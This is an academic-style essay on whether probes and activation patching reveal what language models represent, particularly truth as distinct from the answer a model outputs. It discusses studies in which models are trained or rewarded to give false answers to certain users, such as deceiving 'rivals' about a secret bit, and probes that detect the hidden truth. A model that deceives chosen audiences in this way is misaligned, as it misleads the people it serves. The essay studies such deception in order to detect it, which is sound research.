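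Human feedback brings in standards from outside the text, since a rater may check whether an answer is true. But a rating is also a label, so if raters consistently approve of confident but false answers, training rewards the model for giving them, just as it rewards the classifier for calling a fox at dusk a dog.

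## Language models whose answers depart from the truth

A language model that learns from mistaken ratings may give false answers. Like the photographs of foxes that annotators labelled "dog", these answers can help researchers tell whether an internal state represents the truth or the model's answer. Correct answers can't help with this because the truth and the answer are the same.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. One of its internal states always matches its answer, while another matches the truth 88% of the time, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

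| | State that copies the answer | State that follows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model's answer | 100% | 80.4% |
| Matches the truth | 90% | 88% |
| Matches the truth when the answer is false | 0% | 88% |

Scoring the states against the output favours the copy, and so does scoring them against the truth, because most of the answers are true. Only the 100 false answers show which state follows the truth.

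Most of the studies below score probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At 0, the probe rates every false case above every true one, so reversing its ratings would give a perfect score.

### Models trained to err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained language models to give false answers to some prompts. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and wrong in a systematic way if it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's labels marked a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high, and placed a city in the northern hemisphere if it lay east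 of Greenwich.

Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer, using only Alice's prompts. On those prompts the model's answer, the training label and the truth agree, so a probe can succeed by tracking any of them. To find out which one a probe had learned, they tested it on Bob's prompts and scored it on the questions where Alice's and Bob's labels differ. An AUROC of 1 on these questions means that the probe follows the truth, and 0 means that it matches Bob's labels.

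Early layers gave little signal of any kind. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually still matched the truth on Bob's prompts, although the output didn't. In later layers the results became less predictable, and some probes' predictions matched Bob's answer.

For their main figures, they probed each model at the earliest layer that did nearly as well as its best layer on Alice's prompts. They compared these probes with two last-layer probes: a ceiling, trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and a floor, trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It recovered 75% when the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the floor scored 0.53, the probe 0.79 and the ceiling 0.87.

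As a control, Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels. It reached an AUROC of about 0.862 on his hard questions, against 0.867 for Alice's, so the last layer still represented the truth. Some late probes followed Bob's answers because their training examples did not separate the truth from the answer, and the answer was presumably easier to read near the output.

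In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's labels and prompts didn't follow the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts. This suggests that the middle layers carry both Bob's wrong answer and the right one, whichever name is in the prompt, so an answer that a probe can read there isn't necessarily true.

The best method recovered 92% of the gap on the hard hemisphere questions and 81% on sums. The model needs the correct sum before it can raise the first digit, but a city's longitude doesn't depend on its hemisphere. The hemisphere result therefore suggests that the truth isn't there only as a step towards the error.

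A harder worry to answer is that these models may be describing a mistaken person. Some of the prompts ask whether Bob thinks that a city is in the northern hemisphere, and "yes" may be the correct answer even if the city is in the southern hemisphere. The result may therefore not carry over to a model that gives false answers when it isn't describing someone else's beliefs.

### False worked examples

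Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, got 11 models to give false answers without further training. They gave the models prompts with up to 40 worked examples, followed by a new case to classify. The examples' labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, where every vegetable might be labelled "sport". The 14 main datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text and sorting news by topic.

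Their method, the logit lens, uses no trained probes. It takes a middle layer's activations and applies the step that the network normally applies to its last layer to get the probabilities of the next word. The result is roughly the answer the network would give if it stopped at that layer.

In GPT-J, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. Accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It tended to keep rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues then switched off the later layers of three models and measured their average accuracy.

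| Model | False examples, whole network | False examples, later layers off | Correct examples, whole network | Correct examples, later layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the effect is clear for GPT-J but could be chance for GPT-NeoX, at least at the single cut-off in the table. The paper reports that stopping early also helped the other models, including some trained to follow instructions.

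Two controls support the view that late layers copy the false labels. Switching off five attention components that copy labels from earlier examples closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts, while switching off five random ones barely raised accuracy. When the labels for film reviews were "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative", stopping the computation at an earlier layer did no better than chance. The models were therefore sensitive to what the false labels meant, and weren't just learning an arbitrary set of labels.

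The logit lens is biased towards the output by design, because a middle layer scores well only if it already represents an answer in the last layer's format. It is therefore more impressive that GPT-J's middle layers beat its last one. But the drop in scores in later layers shows only that the true label no longer ranked first. A trained probe might still have found the true label there, as one did in the last layer of Bob's models.

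### A secret bit and two audiences

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tests the late layers more directly. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The user also names two letters to stand for 0 and 1. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't decode the true bit just from which letter comes next.

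On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the task prescribes. Training a probe on these trials to detect the truth therefore uses the same labels as training it to detect the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

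The remedy is to train the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit at the last layer, on rival trials that neither probe was trained on. Four of the models learned the game from rewards, and the model marked "instructed" was only told to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
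|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still read the true bit, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the 0.006 alone that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The probe in that column had about twice as many training examples, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to separating the labels. But more ally trials alone seem unlikely to have corrected a reversed ranking.

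The probe trained on both audiences cannot compute the truth from a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. The truth is the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, so the problem has the same structure as the hallway light with two switches.

The pattern across layers matches the earlier one for Bob. In the models that answered rivals falsely and gave reversed scores, the ally-only probe reached 1.000 at some earlier layer and went wrong at later ones. In Gemma, the probe trained on both audiences reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through the last layer. The last layer therefore still represented the truth, despite its closeness to the false output. That closeness only made it easy for a probe trained solely on examples where the truth and the answer matched to track the answer instead.

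The reward also matters for teleosemantic theories. The model needs the correct bit to reliably give rivals the wrong one. A state that carries the correct bit may therefore have the function of tracking the truth, because tracking it helped the model earn its reward even when its output was false.

The prompt contains the secret bit, however, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version where the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one Gemma model the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is good evidence against simple copying. But the models in this version answered falsely on only some of the rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably failed.

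Copying can't explain a related result either. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt, and they recovered the word from the model's internal states. But that model was withholding the truth rather than denying it.

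### Early layers and the word "not"

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the earliest layers, before the answer dominates the internal states, are not the best place to look either. They trained probes at every layer of four models on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards.

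They then tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes labeled true statements as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds correctly.

A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave in this way, classifying every statement without a "not" correctly and every statement with one incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes of early layers may pick up surface features and that the model hasn't yet computed the truth at that depth.

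The best depth for a probe also varies with the subject. Probes could detect the truth of simple facts in the early to middle layers, but they could detect the truth of sums, or of statements that require counting several cities, only in much later layers. This is perhaps because the model has to do the sum before any state can reflect whether the stated result is correct. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the probes and sometimes helped them generalise.

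Depth also does not neatly separate a model's knowledge from its stated answers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a mathematical problem can be solved and for what the model says about that. Both kinds of probe usually did best in the middle to late layers, then levelled off or got slightly worse. Choosing the best layer for either would therefore often lead to the same part of the network.

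### Other things a truth probe might read

When a probe's output contradicts a model's false answer, the probe may still be detecting a property other than truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers can train and test probes only on well-settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A true statement may also be easy to verify online, for example, or believed by most Westerners.

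Bob's errors can't separate truth from common opinion, because on most of those questions the true answer is also what most people would say. Hardly anyone thinks a sum is right when its first digit is one too high. The secret bit does separate them, because nobody has an opinion about the setting of an imaginary access flag.

The most troublesome alternative to the view that probes detect correctness is that they detect the model's own verdict on an answer. Usually a model endorses its correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases in which the model's verdict was wrong. In those where the model was highly confident, probes built from correctness labels often followed its verdict, rating incorrect answers that it endorsed above correct answers that it rejected.

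The effect developed across the middle to late layers, so it may also affect the middle layers, where Mallen and colleagues had the most success. It persisted after controls for the likelihood and length of the answers. It also appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

| Could the probe be reading this instead of the truth? | Bob's prompts | Secret bit in the prompt | Secret bit inferred |
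|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Not in the middle layers | No | No |
| What most people would say | Yes | No | No |
| A copy of words in the prompt | Mostly not | Yes | Unlikely |
| The model's own verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row is the same throughout because all three designs use questions that the model can answer correctly, so what it has worked out matches the truth. To separate the two, we need questions that the model gets wrong by mistake. A mistake is a different kind of false answer from Bob's, because a mistaken model may have no state that follows the truth, whereas a model that tells a rival the wrong bit has the right one available.

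### When a state counts as a belief

If we are looking for beliefs, a probe that follows the model's own verdict may be more suitable than one that follows the facts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) defines beliefs by their standard of correctness, which is truth. A false belief is defective but still a belief. A state that represents what the model takes to be true should therefore match the truth on most questions and be wrong where the model is mistaken.

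Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. Each comes in degrees.

**Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right about questions we would expect the model to get right, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. The middle layers of Bob's models are fairly accurate, and the secret-bit models are perfectly accurate. But accuracy alone is a weak test. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements in earlier work, probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

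A state that represents truth coherently should mark a statement's negation as false whenever it marks the statement as true, and rephrasing the statement should not change the result. Llama's early layers fail this test badly, but its middle layers pass it when the statements are simple facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and found that probes with only two options, true and false, often classified statements that are neither as one or the other with high confidence. Probes with a third option did much better, so part of that failure came from the probes rather than the models.

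**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects, and the evidence for this is mixed. When Jayabahu trained a probe on two wordings of the queue problem, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings from layer 28 onwards. But a probe trained to read the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent direction for truth, and that having one is closely related to how capable the model is. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a belief that sits at different depths for different sentences, as long as we had a theory of where to look.

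The model should **use** the state as one would use a belief, so that pushing it from true to false makes the model do worse. If the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" changed to false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. This standard has the least support in these studies. Pushing Gemma's activations in the direction that perfectly revealed the bit made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals truthful at the strengths tested. Causal tests like this also have problems, which the next section discusses.

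No state in these experiments does well on all four standards. The middle layers of some models come closest, with good accuracy and, for simple facts, reasonable coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the more standards a state meets, the more it helps to call it a belief, and on that view these states only partly qualify. When a model gives a rival a false answer, I would say more cautiously that it has a state that carries the true answer, but that it is still unclear whether any of its states counts as a belief in that answer.

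### Choosing a layer where truth and answer differ

The practical correction for proximity bias is to compare layers on questions that the model answers falsely. When these are yes-or-no questions, however, a state that matches the truth on 88% of them must match the model's answer on the other 12%, so reporting both scores adds nothing. A state that held the opposite of the model's answer would also match the truth on all of them.

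We therefore need the correct answers too. A researcher can score each layer against the truth twice, once on the questions the model gets right and once on those it gets wrong, and rank the layers by the lower score. In the example at the start of this section, the state that copies the answer scores 100% and 0%. A state that reverses the answer scores 0% and 100%, so both have a lower score of 0%. The state that follows the truth scores 88% both times and ranks above them. The researcher can then test the chosen layer on new questions and report how well it matches the truth and how well it matches the output.

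The false answers should also include both kinds of error. If a model always says "no", it answers falsely only when the truth is "yes", so a state stuck on "yes" would match the truth on every false answer. Jayabahu recommends reporting how often a model answers falsely when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no", because the two models that gave every rival the same answer looked as if they deceived occasionally.

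Scores can also depend on whether the researcher trains a new probe for each comparison. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different instructions about rivals, without changing its weights. For one instruction, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another prompt were both perfect on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. A difference between two layers or two prompts may likewise come from the probes, so a single score for each layer can mislead.

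*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that asking about a property of a word creates a late signal at the position where the answer will appear, and that this signal grows with model size. It recommends checking how well a probe can read the same property from the word itself before treating the late signal as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express.

If the researcher has enough known false answers, she can train the probe on them as well, but she may then have no reason to choose one layer over another. In Gemma, the probe trained on both audiences was perfect from layer 4 to the last layer. Including examples where the truth and the output disagreed removed the bias towards the output, but left nearly all the layers tied. To choose among them, she has to check whether the state handles negation and new subjects, and whether later layers use it.

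When no known false answers are available, the obvious fallback is the rule of Mallen and colleagues, which picks the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on trusted examples. The results on negation show that this rule can fail. Given only simple statements about cities, it would choose a layer near the fourth in Llama, where the probe confuses true and false for negated statements. Adding negated statements to the trusted examples would prevent that particular mistake and take little work, because anyone who knows whether a statement is true also knows whether its negation is.

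Truth probes would be most useful for questions that nobody can check, but labels for those questions are much harder to get. The easy-to-hard test on Bob's models imitates this situation, and recovering 75% of the gap is encouraging. In that test, however, the model answered truthfully on the examples used to train the probe. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always rely on something other than the truth that happens to agree with it on every question people can check. All the false answers would then be to questions people can't check, so nobody could use them to choose a layer.

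## A network that judges sameness, tested by intervention

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads, so researchers also test internal states by intervening on them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses such tests using a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. With letters for items, the answer is "yes" for AABB, where the items within each pair match, and for ABCD, where they differ within each pair. The answer is "no" for AABC, where only the first pair's items match.

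A simple algorithm checks whether each of two pairs matches, then answers "yes" if the two results agree. Suppose a trained network has an internal state that seems to represent whether the second pair matches. According to the paper, the state represents this because it plays the same causal role in the network as the corresponding variable does in the algorithm.

### Copying a state from one run into another

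The theory of causal abstraction makes "the same causal role" exact. It uses a translation, τ, from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(the network after i) = the algorithm after ω(i).

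If we change the network and translate the result, we get what the algorithm would have given after the corresponding change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general account of the theory, starts by stipulating how to translate the internal states, but the network's behaviour can show that this translation is wrong.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching:

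1. Run the network on a base input, AABC. Only the first pair matches, so it answers "no".
2. Run it on a source input, DEFF. Only the second pair matches, so it again answers "no". Save the state under test.
3. Run it on AABC again, but replace that state with the saved one.

If the state represents whether the second pair matches, the network should now behave as if both pairs match and answer "yes". This is a demanding prediction because the network answered "no" to both inputs without the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

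### Why the last state always has control

If the researcher asks only which state controls the answer, she will always pick the state just before the output. When she copies this "answer state" from the source run into the base run, the network gives the source run's answer, whatever the base input was. In the example, it still outputs "no".

Suppose each pair matches half the time, independently of the others. Over many swaps, the two states score as follows.

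| | State for the second pair | Answer state |
|---|---|---|
| Output equals the source run's answer | 50% | 100% |
| Output is what "the second pair matches" predicts | 100% | 50% |

The prediction combines the first pair of the base input with the second pair of the source input, but the answer state depends on both pairs of the source. They agree only when the two inputs' first pairs show the same relation, which happens half the time.

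In a network where each layer depends only on the one below, copying the whole input or any complete layer from the source run gives that run's answer, so the last layer isn't special. As with information, the effect of copying grows towards the output when we copy only parts of layers.

In practice, researchers nearly always look at parts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Adding noise to the landmark's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the final state at the end of the prompt must recover all 18.6, because the network computes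 its answer from that state alone.

Meng and colleagues called the strong effect just before the answer "unsurprising" and treated the earlier one as their discovery. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four models, including two that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and also focused on the early site. This seems the right choice, but it relies on the researchers' judgement, because a ranking by size of effect would have put the final state first.

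Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the bias with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron makes "Prize" likely if both words are there. A researcher starts with random words and restores one part of the circuit at a time. Restoring the early component does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron makes "Prize" likely because its saved value already contains what the earlier parts contributed.

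The opposite procedure starts with "Nobel Peace" and replaces one part at a time with its value from the random words. It finds the early component, the neuron and both input words, because losing any of them prevents the answer. But if either of two early components is enough to produce the answer, replacing only one has no effect, and restoring works better. Using both procedures helps to find early states, but it doesn't exclude late ones, because restoring the answer state always restores the answer and disrupting that state always disrupts it.

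Such redundancy also makes failed interventions hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. They report that in one study, these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Pushing Gemma's activations along the direction for the secret bit barely changed its answers, possibly because the model was using another copy of the bit.

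*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a restored output as evidence that the component encodes information causally involved in the behaviour. The answer state does encode such information, but it may be only which answer to give. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the places where information becomes causally effective from its source in the network's weights. Those places can be bottlenecks that collect results from elsewhere.

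### Predicted effects across many inputs

A better test checks whether the network gives the predicted answer over many different swaps. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three hidden layers on the sameness task, which it solved perfectly. They then tested three hypotheses about its internal states. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for layers of 16 units, where guessing would score 50%.

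| What the states might represent | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Which item comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Layer 3, the layer nearest the output, did no better than chance, like the answer state in the calculation above. Scoring states by a specific prediction therefore removed the advantage of being near the output.

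The variables didn't correspond to separate groups of units. The best groups Geiger and colleagues tried in layer 1 scored only 73%, so they used gradient descent to find a rotation of the layer's activations that separated the variables. The table reports accuracy on the same swaps they used to learn the rotation. A later replication found a similar drop in layer 3 on swaps held out from training.

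Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what a state represents. If the state for the second pair held the two items themselves, copying "F and F" into the run on AABC would also produce "yes". Geiger and colleagues found a case like this in BERT. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and it judged whether the first sentence made the second true. A state in layer 9 of 12 appeared to represent whether one word entailed the other, with 100% accuracy. But they could split that state almost perfectly into two parts that carried the identities of the individual words, and they concluded that it really stored two words.

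The same attempt failed in the sameness network, where it scored 51%. This is good evidence that the state carries the relation between the items and not just the items. But a researcher can test only the alternatives she thinks of. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a swap reveals only how a network handles what differs between the two inputs. Swapping between inputs about the Colosseum and the Louvre can locate states that deal with the landmark, but not states that deal with the fact that the answer is a place.

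### Several uses and the right causes

Predicted effects rule out the answer state as a representation of the second pair, but it could still represent whether the two relations agree, which is what the network is supposed to judge. The answer state predicts this perfectly as long as the answers are correct. To tell whether it represents agreement or only the answer, we need to look at what else the network does with it.

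Baker and colleagues treat actual use as one standard for representation, no more correct than standards based on information or a usable format. Actual use is also too weak a standard to exclude the answer state, which affects behaviour more directly than any earlier state. A state represents the target only if the network uses it as information about the target.

Suppose the network also counts the trials on which the relations agreed. Copying the state for the second pair from DEFF into AABC should make the network answer "yes" and add one to the count. Copying the answer state from a run that ended in "yes" changes the answer but not the count. This test rules out states that come after the paths to the answer and the count separate, but it doesn't rule out the input, which affects both. We therefore still need to check for the specific predicted effect.

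Another test would add a cue on a random half of the trials that reverses the correct answers, so the network should output "no" when the relations agree and "yes" when they don't. A state that represents agreement should stay the same with or without the cue; the cue should change only how the network uses it. The answer state changes with the cue, so copying it from a reversed trial where the relations agree into a normal trial would make the network output "no".

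We also have to check which inputs produce each value of the state, because effects downstream of the state can't show which value stands for a match. If the algorithm's variables for both pairs used 1 for "different" instead of "same", the answer wouldn't change, since two results agree exactly when their opposites agree.

| Test of the answer state | As "the second pair matches" | As "the relations agree" |
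|---|---|---|
| Copying it controls the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted answers, one instruction | 50% | 100% |
| Predicted answers, instruction varied | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted effect on the count | No | No |
| Information about the target, one instruction | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the target, instruction varied | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the network makes a mistake, the answer state follows the answer. The state passes as a representation of agreement only when the network has one instruction and uses its judgement for nothing else. If such a network never made mistakes, these tests couldn't show whether the state represented the condition in the world or only the answer.

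The same part of a state also has to both carry the information and affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an intervention can mislead when this isn't so. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 if a pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, but nothing downstream responds to it. The second can change the output, but it is always 0 when the network runs normally. If we copy only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the state (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The output may then change as predicted, even though the network never uses this route without the intervention.

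### Translations that do the network's work

Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations as translations, which keeps the network's internal format close to the original. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the sameness experiment with more flexible, non-linear translations. The algorithm that computes whether each pair matches then fitted all three layers almost perfectly, including the layer nearest the output, which had scored poorly with rotations.

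The flexible translations also fitted networks that couldn't do the task, scoring over 80% on a sameness network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". An algorithm for this task fitted untrained models with 100% accuracy.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable translation exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The main assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A flexible enough translation can then recover both inputs from the activations, calculate the algorithm's output after the swap, and write in a state that produces that output. The translation performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. This resembles the problem with powerful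 probes, and intervening on the network doesn't remove it.

Allowing only linear translations avoids the trivial result, but a network may store some variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. But they note that their proof requires perfect information about the network and doesn't show that the translation could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs.

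*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a network implements any algorithm for which some translation exists, however complicated, but denies that every such claim explains much. If a child has learned a general way of judging sameness with shapes and faces, she should also manage with arrows pointing up and down. Likewise, a translation learned from shapes should still predict the effects of swaps with arrows. This is a sensible test, and it is harder to pass by building the answers into the translation. It also helps show whether the state nearest the output best represents agreement, if the new trials include a changed instruction or a second use of the judgment. New trials that only contain more shapes would leave the answer state as good a candidate for representing agreement as before.

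### What the role leaves open

The paper proposes that a network's state inherits its content from the variable whose role it plays. But the proposal assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. For example, if the inputs represent two facial expressions, the state represents that the expressions are the same.

The same network could compare arrows, coins or patterns of pixels, and every interchange intervention would give the same result as long as the input values were the same. The state's causal role supports "these two items match" over "say yes", but it doesn't determine what the items are. The state represents a match between images if the inputs represent images, or between faces if they represent faces. The distality problem remains, but it now concerns what the inputs represent.

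We could try to extend the causal role beyond the network by intervening on the faces. The state doesn't change if someone changes her expression while the camera keeps sending the old image, but it may change if the image changes while her expression stays the same. These interventions favour the image, just as holding early visual activity fixed favoured that activity over the face.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, raise a similar objection about networks that seem to recognise a person's age. Such a network may respond only to wrinkles and longer ear lobes. They argue that if it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly indicated wrinkles.

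They also compare internal states to falling dominoes. The first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. Saying that the second tile represents the first doesn't help explain why the third falls, because the first affects the third only through the second. This is a good argument against using content to explain the next step in a chain, but a weaker one against using content to explain success. For example, the firing of the toad's neurons is enough to explain why it snaps, but an explanation of why it gets food also has to mention the worm.

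Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya want the system itself to be able to discover its errors. A person who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, and if they don't, she can correct herself. This gives her state a standard that the wrinkle detector lacks. But she learns about the taste through her senses too, so someone could still say her state is about a pattern of sensations, white now and salty later. Their proposal also implies that a simple feedforward network never represents anything, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the sameness network represents sameness.

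Causal role also has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose the network treats two different items, G and H, as a match. We would like to say it misrepresents them as the same. But another algorithm, with a variable for "the same, or G and H", describes the network perfectly, and on that description the network makes no mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that we might still prefer the simpler algorithm if it predicts behaviour better in general, or if the larger system treats the response to G and H as an error and tends to correct it. Correction is the stronger reason because it depends on the system rather than on our convenience. But the state's content then depends partly on what the system learns to get right, not only on the state's current causal role.
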